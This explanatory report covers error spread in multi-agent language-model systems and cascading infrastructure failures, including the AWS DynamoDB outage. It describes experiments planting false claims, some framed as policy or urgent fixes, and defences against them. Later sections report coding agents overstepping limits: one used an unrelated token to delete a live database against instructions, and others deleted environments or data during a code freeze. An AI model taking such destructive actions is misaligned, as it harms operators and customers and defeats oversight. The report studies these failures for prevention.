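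While few agents have adopted the claim, this equation is roughly equivalent to multiplying coverage by 1 − δ + βρ each round. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the message graph, the map of who reads whom. It is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the table of connections, and it equals the factor by which copies of a message would multiply each round, in the long run, if every agent forwarded everything. In a group of three agents who all read each other, ρ is 2 because each copy an agent receives would go out to the two others. Coverage grows at first if βρ is greater than δ, meaning that agents pass the claim on faster than they recover from it.

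Suppose the mug shop has three such agents, for prices, stock and advertising. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for groups in which every agent reads every other. With those values, βρ is 0.74, which is about thirty times δ. The growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.74, or about 1.7. If only the pricing agent has adopted the 7-euro claim at the start, coverage is 33%. After one round it is 57%, which is 1.7 times as much. After two rounds it is 75%. Growth has slowed by then because fewer agents are left to adopt the claim, and coverage eventually levels off at about 96%.

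The values in this calculation come from another setting. Xie and colleagues measured them by tracking how a random, meaningless codeword spread in groups of five agents. They counted an agent as having adopted the codeword if its output contained the exact string. An agent has no reason to doubt a codeword, but it might well question a case of mugs priced at 7 euros.

The model also has to start from an error that some agent has made, not from an average error rate. Suppose one of the three agents starts with the claim in 3 runs out of 100. Each agent then has an average probability of 1%. If someone enters 1% for every agent, the equation eventually gives about 96% coverage across all runs. But the other 97 runs have no claim to spread, so true coverage can't exceed 3%. The equation fails here because it treats the agents' probabilities as independent, when one agent's adoption depends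 on another's.

### The one-way chain

When agents work in a line, the condition for early growth strangely predicts no growth. Suppose the pricing agent writes to the stock agent, which writes to the advertising agent, and no agent writes back. A forwarded message stops at the end of the line, so in the long run no copies are left and ρ is zero. Then βρ is also zero, which is less than any positive δ, so the condition is not met.

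The claim still travels down the line. With the same β of 0.37 and δ of 0.025, the full equation shows coverage rising from 33% to 45% after one round and 56% after two. The condition is right only about the long run. No other agent can pass the claim back to the pricing agent, so once that agent recovers it stays recovered, and eventually the others recover too. But at a recovery rate of 2.5% a round, the probability that the pricing agent still holds the claim takes about 27 rounds to fall by half. The experiments behind the estimates lasted five rounds, and by the end of a short job the last agent may already have acted on the claim.

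Xie and colleagues don't discuss the zero radius. For chains they fit the full equation, which gives a β of 0.92 and a δ of 0.005, and in their codeword experiment 92% of agents in the chain had adopted the codeword by the end. They report how far βρ exceeds δ only for two other arrangements. They do call their risk measure, the ratio of βρ to δ, a heuristic and "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". Designers of agent chains should therefore use the full equation instead of this ratio.

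The full equation's fit to chains doesn't test whether it can follow an error from one end of a chain to the other. The fitted curve gives every agent the same starting probability, although the codeword entered at only one agent. The estimates of β also vary, from 0.37 when every agent reads every other to 0.92 in the chain, so a value measured in one arrangement may not hold in another.

### Planted errors in six frameworks

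Xie and colleagues also tested six widely used frameworks, which are software packages for building groups of agents. They planted a false claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the standing instructions of the agent that began the work. Every agent adopted the claim in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth, LangChain. The groups had only three or four agents, and some included a reviewer, which didn't reliably stop the spread.

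How far the claim spread depended heavily on which agent received it. In LangGraph, a supervisor hands out work and collects the results. A claim planted with the supervisor reached every agent, but one planted with a worker reached only 9.7% coverage. In CrewAI, which has a manager, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all agents read a shared conversation history, and the claim reached nearly all of them within about three steps.

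An error in a shared history or notes file stays there until someone edits it, and any agent that reads the file can pick it up. If the pricing agent writes "case of mugs: 7 euros" in the mug shop's shared notes, correcting that agent leaves the note in place. The stock agent can still read it tomorrow, and so can an agent the owner adds next week.

In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages and found that whether the claims reached the final output depended heavily on how they were presented. Plain claims rarely got through, except in MetaGPT, where they affected 46.7% of runs on mathematical tasks. Claims presented as company policy or an urgent security fix reached the final output in at least 76.7% of runs, and often in all of them, in every framework except CrewAI. Nobody deliberately presents an accidental error this way, so the results for plain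 claims may be a better guide to ordinary mistakes. But a wrong price that comes straight from the shop's own database may look official enough to get through.

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the error and tracked a claim in messages, not an action on a live system. The difference matters for recovery because an agent can drop a false claim as soon as it reads a correction, but if the stock agent has already ordered 500 cases of mugs because of that claim, the order remains. The experiments also don't cover how a wrong action can spread through infrastructure without any agent believing anything false.

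### Checking messages on the way

As a defence, Xie and colleagues placed a program between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones go through. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the program returns the message to the sender for rewriting. It treats all other claims as uncertain, and its mode determines how many of these it checks against outside evidence.

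The defence kept the false claim out of the final output in an average of 89% of runs in its fastest mode and 94% in its strictest, which used nearly three times as much text processing for each usable result. But in LangGraph, the fastest mode succeeded in only 58% of runs when the claim was presented as policy. The averages include plain claims, which seldom reached the output even without a defence. Excluding them lowers the fastest mode's average to about 86%.

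Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it worked much less well, averaging 32%. Recognising false claims achieved little unless the program acted on them. When the researchers left the checks on but switched off the blocking and rewriting, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about the same as with no defence.

The defence seems to work by slowing the claim's spread. In LangGraph, the fastest mode reduced the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, and final coverage fell from 80% to 18%. But the estimated recovery rate was then zero, so βρ was still greater than δ, and under the model the claim would keep spreading if the agents kept talking. Slowing the spread was enough for these short tasks, but an agent team that runs all day would also need a way to remove false claims from circulation.

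### Agents that correct one another

Passing work between agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models made on their own. In 500 runs, two or three models in turn answered questions on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which was higher when reference facts and an AI judge gave its claims less support.

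In chains of three models, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. At each handover, the researchers also matched claims in one answer with claims in the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next model corrected it | 35.2% |
| The error stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| The error became weaker | 19.4% |
| The next model deleted the claim | 11.4% |
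| The error became worse | 7.3% |
| The next model spoiled or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

So errors were far more likely to shrink than to grow. But factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute this partly to models removing accurate details along with the doubtful ones. An answer can get a better hallucination score by claiming less, which may be acceptable in an encyclopedia but not in a price list that has to be complete.

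Some of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. The models' average scores match the scores at each position so exactly that GPT-5.3 must have gone first in every run of the main experiment, and Llama 3 70B third whenever there was a third. Llama had the lowest score of the three models, so a chain that ends with it will appear to remove errors. In other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338. That is worse than 0.272 but better than the 0.418 that GPT-5.3 averaged when it answered first, which suggests that reading earlier answers does help.

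These results are compatible with the near-total spread that Xie and colleagues found. Jamshidi and colleagues' models were all answering the same question, so each could check an earlier claim against what it had learned in training. That training can help a model spot a mistake about chloroplasts, but it doesn't cover where a company keeps its data or what a case of mugs costs, so the model may have little choice but to rely on what the previous agent reported. Jamshidi and colleagues' design also lists planted errors and chains of five and seven models, which would have allowed a closer comparison, but the paper reports no results for them.

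## How a wrong action spreads through a live system

A wrong change to live state stays in place until something changes it back. In the meantime other programs act on it, and the damage can spread even if all of them work as designed. This can happen in at least four ways:

- **Stale check:** a check that was true when a program made it is false by the time the action it permits takes effect.
- **Dependence:** other services need the changed state in order to work.
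- **Overload that outlasts its cause:** retries and backlogs keep a system down after someone has repaired the original fault.
- **Interacting controllers:** several automatic controllers each respond correctly to what the others did, and together they make things worse.

All four mechanisms appeared in October 2025, when a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, databases and other computing services, disrupted its Northern Virginia region for about fourteen and a half hours. The programs involved were conventional automation that followed fixed rules, not language-model agents. The same mechanisms apply to agents because they arise when programs change live state without review while other programs are reading and changing it, regardless of how the programs choose their actions.

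The times below, in Pacific time on the night of October 19 to 20, come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 PM | The address record of the DynamoDB database service becomes empty |
| 12:38 AM | Engineers trace the trouble to that record |
| 2:25 AM | The record is correct again, but server management collapses under its backlog |
| 4:14 AM | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the management programs |
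| 5:28 AM | Server management recovers, and a backlog of network settings begins to move |
| 6:52 AM | Monitoring detects that health checks are failing on healthy machines |
| 9:36 AM | Engineers switch off the automatic removal of capacity |
| 10:36 AM | Network settings reach new servers at normal speed |
| 1:50 PM | Customers can launch servers normally |
| 2:20 PM | The last of the main disruptions ends |

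### An old plan replaces a new one

To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which machines should receive traffic and how much each should get. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails.

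Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one last applied. That night one Enactor passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. While it retried its updates, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The delayed Enactor then reached DynamoDB's main regional address and, because its check was long out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one.

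Meanwhile, the second Enactor had started a routine clean-up to delete plans many generations older than the one it had just applied. The old plan was old enough to qualify, so the clean-up deleted it even though it was now in use. This emptied the address record and left the system in an inconsistent state. No Enactor could apply a later plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

The clean-up relied on the normally safe assumption that nothing uses a very old plan. Without the clean-up, DynamoDB would have had an outdated list of addresses, which would probably have done much less harm than an empty one.

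In this case, a second check at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan, but such a check isn't always enough. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two language-model agents working on the same Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software runs and configures programs. One agent had to find and repair every service running a faulty version. The other had to copy whatever version a service called geo was running to prepare a "canary", a trial copy that would later take a little live traffic.

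The repair agent listed the services before the canary existed, and the canary agent copied geo's version before the repair. Both agents reported success, but the cluster ended up with a canary running the faulty version, which would raise no alarm until it received traffic. A check when the canary agent created its copy would have passed, because the version it had read was still current and went out of date just afterwards. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the right version.

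The repair agent even saw the new canary in its closing check, but judged it to be outside the incident it had to fix.

### Services that needed the record

An empty record prevented any program from opening a new connection to DynamoDB's regional address. Customers who kept copies of their tables in other regions could use those, though the copies fell out of sync with Northern Virginia. Customers' existing servers kept running, but new ones failed to launch. The outage also affected AWS's own tools, and engineers had to repair some of them before they could continue the recovery.

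Some dependencies were accidental. Redshift, a large-scale data analysis service, had a defect that made it look up user groups through Northern Virginia. As a result, customers in every AWS region could not run queries with one common kind of login for about an hour and a half.

Designers can prepare for the failure of a dependency by giving a service a fallback. AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, switched to another region as intended. Its designers had also set it to skip the subsystem that provides account information if requests to that subsystem failed. But the subsystem returned invalid answers instead of failing, which caused the Support Center to lock out legitimate customers until 2:40 AM.

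The same weakness applies to an agent's wrong actions, because a wrong value usually looks like any other value. The mug shop's checkout can switch to yesterday's prices if the price database goes down, but nothing triggers that switch if the database wrongly lists a case of mugs at 7 euros.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

If the failure had spread only through dependence, the outage could have ended soon after 2:25 AM, when the record was correct again. Instead, the disruption lasted nearly twelve more hours, more than four times as long as the original fault.

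AWS manages its physical servers with leases, which expire unless they are renewed. A server can't take on new customer work without a current lease. Renewing a lease requires a check every few minutes, and that check needs DynamoDB, so leases slowly ran out while DynamoDB was down that night. When it came back, the management programs tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many that leases timed out before the programs could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. The programs stayed busy but made no progress, a condition AWS calls "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this. Restarting the programs eventually helped because it emptied their queues.

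Bronson and colleagues named such events in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). In a metastable failure, a temporary shock overloads a system, and the system's own behaviour keeps it overloaded after the shock has passed. AWS doesn't use the term, but the collapse at 2:25 AM fits it well.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulate the best-known kind of metastable failure, a retry storm. A server can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. The client's software resends a request every four steps until it gets an answer. The server needs four steps to work through a queue of 140 requests, so once a surge pushes the queue beyond that length, each new request is sent at least twice before its answer arrives. The normal 30 requests per step then become at least 60. The queue keeps growing even though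 customer demand is back to normal, and the server spends much of its effort on requests it has already answered.

Language-model agents can add to a retry storm. A pricing agent that retries a failed database call adds to the load on the database, and 100 copies of it might all start retrying at once.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 21 failures of this type from a search of hundreds of public incident reports. A few are only plausible cases, because the reports lacked detail. Retries sustained more than half of the failures. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by refusing some requests. At least four of the fifteen major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable. The sample can't show how common these failures are, because the incidents were severe enough to be reported publicly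 and were chosen for fitting the pattern.

Companies accept the risk of running systems close to their limits because it saves money. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at full load, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can handle.

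Bronson and colleagues regard the loop that sustains the overload, rather than the event that triggered it, as the root cause. Brooker (2021) calls this uncontroversial in a review of their paper. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also want to ask which decisions feed the loop. In their simulation, refusing customers' requests would treat a symptom, whereas having the server answer new requests before repeated ones, or making clients wait longer after each failed attempt, can remove the problem.

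Predicting these failures is harder than explaining them. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models with simulators to find the conditions that make a service vulnerable, but an engineer still has to build and refine a model of that service.

### Controllers that react to one another

A controller is a program that measures something and acts to bring it closer to a target. AWS uses controllers to check its load balancers, the machines that spread incoming requests over many servers, and take unhealthy ones out of use. After server management recovered at 5:28 AM, new servers started faster than their network settings could reach them, and the health-check system put some into service anyway. These servers failed a check, passed the next and failed again, so the system kept removing machines from DNS and adding them back.

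This switching overloaded the health-check system and delayed its checks. The delays triggered another automatic response, which moved traffic away from entire groups of data centres and took working machines out of use. Removing a machine that fails its check and moving traffic away from a site that seems to be in trouble are both sensible rules, but together they left some customers with too few machines for their traffic. The connection errors stopped after engineers switched off the automatic removal. AWS later said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can lose this way.

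Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a similar incident at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active, and each active server sent it a regular signal. After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send their signals. The manager treated them as crashed too, so it put them to sleep and woke replacements. Sleep took effect almost immediately but waking took longer, so the old servers were gone before the replacements were ready, and the replacements became overloaded in turn. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

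The researchers designed a new manager that wakes replacement servers first and delays putting the old ones to sleep. They proved that it settles down after a shock, but only under simplifying assumptions, such as overload ending as soon as enough servers are active.

Some of these loops run through something the designers did not consider. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep to cool down, a load balancer treated it as idle and sent it more work, and it overheated again. Testing either program alone would probably have found nothing wrong, because the two affected each other through the server's temperature.

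Two competent agents could create such a loop in the mug shop. Suppose the pricing agent cuts prices when the warehouse is full, and the stock agent places large orders when sales are strong. A price cut increases sales, so the stock agent places a large order. The order fills the warehouse, and the pricing agent cuts prices again. A reviewer who saw only one of these decisions might well approve it.

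### Remedies for stale checks

The simplest remedy is to check again just before writing. But if the check and the write are separate operations, something can still change between them. It is safest to combine them into a single operation that happens completely or not at all. If the Enactor had compared plan numbers as part of each update, it would have left the newer plan in place.

Another remedy gives every record a version number that goes up with each change. The agent notes the number when it reads the record, and its write succeeds only if the number is still the same. Engineers call this compare-and-set. Nobody has to predict what might change, but the check also blocks writes after changes that don't matter.

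Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared these remedies on a test database with sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. They changed the data between the check and the write, sometimes making the action unsafe and sometimes leaving it safe. They also tested five dangers that their written safety conditions didn't mention.

| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, known dangers | Harmless changes that blocked a write | Unlisted dangers missed |
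|---|---|---|---|
| Separate check before the write | 45.5% | None | Not reported |
| Version number | None | 80% | 2 of 5 |
| Safety condition, checked as part of the write | None | None | 5 of 5 |

The separate check did no better than no check, but only because the researchers placed every change between the check and the write. When other programs wrote at random times, at most 0.2% of writes with a separate check were unsafe, compared with up to 66% of attempts with no check.

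Whether to use a version number or a safety condition depends on how well the designers know the dangers. The version number caught three unlisted dangers because they involved a change to the same record. It missed two others because the change was elsewhere, such as when a new job started using a file that the agent was about to delete.

Adding the missing condition didn't fully solve this either. If the other program was still registering its use of the file, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials. The deletions stopped only when both programs had to take the same lock first.

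A lock reserves a record so that others have to wait. Locks usually expire, because otherwise a program that crashed while holding one would block everyone else indefinitely. But a slow program may still be working when its lock expires. If it then writes, it is acting on stale permission, as the Enactor did, so an expiring lock works best with a version number that the database checks when the program writes. Expiry can also create a great deal of work when thousands of locks run out in one night, as happened with AWS's leases.

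Language models can also misreport the version number they read. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the model to repeat that number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the new version. The problem disappeared when the software running the agent recorded the number instead.

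The feedback an agent gets after a blocked write also affects whether it tries the unsafe action again. Models did so after 48.2% of blocks when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate was 1.6% when they were told which condition had failed and what the current value was. These were mostly small open models, so larger ones might respond differently.

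### Agents that think for minutes

A conventional program may take a few milliseconds between reading a record and writing to it, but an agent may take minutes because a language model has to interpret what it read and decide what to do. Suppose a record changes once an hour on average, at random times. The chance that it changes is about 1 in 360,000 during a 10-millisecond gap and 1 − e^(−5/60), or about 8%, during a five-minute gap. If the agent's decision depends on twenty such records, the chance that at least one changes in five minutes is about 81%. A strict version check on all twenty would then reject about four writes in five.

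Training may not prepare models for changes that happen while they think. According to *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026), conventional reasoning training keeps the environment still during that time. That suits many coding tasks, but a price or a web page can change before the model acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) found that agents operating web browsers also have a delay between reading a page and acting on it, which can last several seconds or longer. It recommends checking the page for relevant changes immediately before acting.

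Even in simple work, a check can often go stale before the agent acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office-type tasks with at least two tool calls and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between one call and a later one. In a simulated Slack workspace, the gap between two calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Combining them into one reduced it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. Calls can be combined this way only when the decision between them is simple enough for ordinary software to make.

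The problem gets worse when several agents change the same data. In a small test in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote to one shared entry, and the system kept only the last write. Agents silently overwrote each other's work in all 20 trials.

Lyu and colleagues tested pairs of agents on ten office and server-management workloads, with ten trials each. Uncoordinated agents produced an acceptable result in only 13% of trials, but the researchers built every workload to contain a conflict, so this figure doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use. When the researchers added locks, the agents read so widely and held their locks so long that they often waited for each other, and working in parallel was only 4% faster than taking turns. When agents worked freely and started again after a conflict, they were slower than when they took turns and processed 1.83 times as much text.

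The researchers' own system tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides whether the change matters and which of its actions to redo. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents work in turn. In five of the hundred trials, however, the agent was told of a change and misjudged whether it mattered. Relying on the model's judgement therefore brings back some of the risk that a fixed rule would remove.

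When several agents write code together, checking that the files they have read are still current can work better than giving each agent a separate copy. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rejected an agent's change to a file if any file the agent had read had since changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the teams' code passed an average of 82.5% of tests per project, compared with 63.8% when agents worked on separate copies and merged them at the end. But using only one agent may sometimes be the safest way to avoid conflicts. A single agent scored higher than the team on the same measure with both of the other models tested, by 75.3% to 70.5% with Qwen 3.6 Plus and 65.2% to 63.2% with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

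Agents can also mishandle a change after they learn of it. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested a main agent that kept working while helpers sent it results, some of them late, repeated or out of date. In one example, a helper reports that all tests pass, and another then changes the code, so the report is out of date but isn't marked that way. Nine agents completed an average of 26.0% of tasks when results arrived during their work and 29.7% when all results arrived together. The difference is small, but every agent did worse when results arrived during its work. Asking three of the agents to rebuild their plan after each result raised their scores for handling new results by only 2.6 to 3.5 points out of 100.

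### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, leaving little time to stop and think. When a system has both properties, he thought, small failures will sooner or later combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent.

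He also warned that safety devices add complexity of their own. In the AWS outage, for example, the company ran three Enactors so that the failure of one wouldn't matter, but the fault could occur only with more than one running. Later that night, health checks meant to protect customers from broken machines removed working ones. Still, complexity and tight coupling are easy to find in a system after it has failed, and the theory doesn't predict how long a system will run before an accident.

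The main reply to Perrow's theory came from researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied what they called high-reliability organisations. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air-traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backup systems, close attention to small failures, and a habit of letting whoever knows most take charge in an emergency. Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-accidents behind an apparently excellent safety record and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

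The reply is less reassuring for unattended agents than for aircraft carriers, because most of the practices it relies on are things people do while the system is running. Removing the reviewer takes away some of those people. It also tightens the coupling, since the time a proposal spends waiting in a manager's queue is slack.

But designers can restore slack without bringing a person back into the process. The redesigned cluster manager does this by waiting for the replacement servers to wake before it puts the old ones to sleep.

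## How much damage a single action can do

In the AWS outage, the damage grew over hours as programs reacted to one another. A single action can also cause some failures by itself. The mug shop's agent sets one price at a time, so each mistake affects one product. But if its database login also lets it delete whole tables, one wrong command can remove every price.

### What determines the damage

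Four things largely determine how much harm a wrong action can do:

- The agent's permissions limit what it can change. It usually proves them with a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that a program sends with each request).
- The action's reach is the number of records, customers and other programs it affects.
- Some actions take effect at once, while others wait for a set period in which somebody can cancel them.
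- The copies needed for recovery may survive the action or share the fate of the original.

An action is irreversible if no later action can fully remove its effects. By this definition, even a deletion with a perfect backup is partly irreversible, because restoring the shop's deleted prices doesn't bring back customers who bought mugs elsewhere in the meantime.

Keeping copies in several regions protects data when a data centre burns down, but not when a deletion covers every region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion fund, including the copies in other regions. The fund would have lost everything it stored with Google if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

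None of these factors determines how likely the agent is to make a mistake. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the shop's agent takes 4,800 actions a day and sets 48 wrong prices, each of which costs the shop 10 euros. Wrong prices then cost 480 euros a day. Suppose also that one action in a million deletes the whole price database, which costs 100,000 euros. Deletions then cost an average of 4,800 × 0.000001 × 100,000 = 480 euros a day, the same as wrong prices. But the owner can budget for wrong prices, whereas one deletion might close the shop.

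The rare mistake is also much harder to measure. In 20 working days, the agent takes 96,000 actions. An agent that deleted the database once in every 32,000 actions on average, or about once every seven working days, would still have a 5% chance of getting through those 20 days without a deletion. So the owner learns little about the risk from a month without trouble, whereas in principle she needs only an afternoon to find out what the agent's login allows it to do.

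A small mistake can do a lot of damage. Adversa AI, a security company, collected nine cases of coding agents destroying data and concluded that the agent was usually trying to do something correct and routine, such as clearing a cache. The damage came from details like how a command line expands a tilde. On many systems an unquoted "~" stands for the user's home folder, so an agent that tries to remove a stray folder named "~" can delete all the user's files.

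### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS, founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, caused the company to lose its live database. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* dates the loss to 24 April 2026.

According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging (test) environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete storage. Railway's system didn't require confirmation, and in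 nine seconds a single request deleted the live database and the backups kept in the same volume.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had records of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of his newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment service was still billing them.

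Crane wrote his account before he knew whether the data could be recovered. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and reports that the company recovered all the data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore probably disruption and extra work rather than missing data.

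The two accounts differ on what tokens Railway offered. Crane complains that every token gave full access and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to one workspace or project, but admits that this choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. The token in this case covered the whole account. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict where a token works but not which operations it can perform, so Crane's complaint still holds for a token meant only for web domains. But a token restricted to staging would probably have stopped this deletion.

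They also describe the backups differently. Crane believed the deletion had destroyed them. Abdelwahab says it made them look unavailable on Railway's website, but the offsite copies survived. Crane couldn't reach those copies for three days, and 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

The mistake was much worse because the agent used Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately. Deletions made through Railway's website were delayed by 48 hours and could be undone. If the agent's request had gone through the website's process, Crane might only have needed to cancel it. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

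When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its instructions. This confession, as Crane calls it, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action. It matters more that the deletion went ahead even though, according to Crane, the instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked. An agent can break an instruction, so whether a deletion request works depends on the agent's permissions.

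Not every deletion can be recovered the same way. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked for the help PocketOS got and was told that the cases were very different. The PocketOS agent had deleted a whole volume, which Railway's snapshot covered, while this customer's volume still existed and only its contents were gone.

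### Cost Explorer: whose fault was it?

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper said engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both the newspaper's claims and Amazon's reply.

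Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" for the event and denies that AI was the cause. It told the Financial Times it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon also says the event affected a single service and prompted no customer inquiries.

Amazon says the engineer had broader permissions than expected. This fits the account of the employees, who said the tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. Amazon argues, surely correctly, that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with those permissions.

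AI may still have made a difference. Amazon can rule this out only by showing that a person or an ordinary script would have been just as likely to delete the environment. An engineer with too much access might go years without considering such a drastic repair. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its statement gives no figures.

One senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the Kiro agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Both statements can be true, because users can change which actions Kiro may take without asking. The published accounts don't establish whether somebody changed that setting or approved the deletion without understanding its effect, so the employees' argument is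 incomplete.

The employees also assume that a reviewer would have refused the action. That is likely for something as conspicuous as deleting a live environment, but not certain, because approval requests often show a command without its consequences. Narrower permissions could also have prevented the deletion, even without a review.

The outage probably would not have happened without both the excessive access and the unchecked decision, so each side can point to a real cause and still be wrong to rule out the other's. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the misconfigured role was a dormant fault, and the agent's action activated it.

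The two explanations call for different precautions. If the problem is access, the company should narrow permissions, as the next section describes. This protects against careless people and faulty scripts as well as agents, and nobody has to predict which will go wrong. But it can't help when the job requires the dangerous permission, as it does for an agent whose task is to rebuild environments. If the problem is the unchecked decision, a second person should approve destructive changes. That can work even when the agent needs the permission, but it causes delay and depends on the reviewer's attention.

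If agents choose drastic repairs more often than people do, giving an agent its operator's permissions would be a mistake even when those permissions are appropriate for the operator.

Amazon's response included "mandatory peer review for production access". Colleagues might review who receives access, which would address the misconfigured role, or they might review changes to live systems, which would address the unchecked decision. The Financial Times reported that the engineers hadn't needed the second approval that such changes normally require. Peer review is also a sensible remedy for user error, so the new safeguards don't seem to contradict Amazon's claim of simple user error, although The Decoder thinks the two are hard to reconcile.

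A later rule in Amazon's retail business suggests the tool may matter, because it singles out changes made with AI. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported four serious incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week, including six hours in which customers couldn't check out. According to the newspaper's report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a briefing note then required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon described its review of the site as normal business. The rule concerns another division and other outages, so it can't settle what happened in December.

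The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the Financial Times linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon says the claim that this incident affected AWS is entirely false. The Decoder also reports a narrower denial, that the incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service".

### Replit and a lost television season

Two other well-known deletions are less well documented publicly. In one, according to The Information, the AI coding company Replit's service deleted the contents of a customer's database without permission in the summer of 2025. Danilchenko, a developer, writes in the blog post *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* that this happened in July during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Neither source is first-hand. If the code-freeze detail is right, the freeze was an instruction, and the agent was still technically able to delete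 the data.

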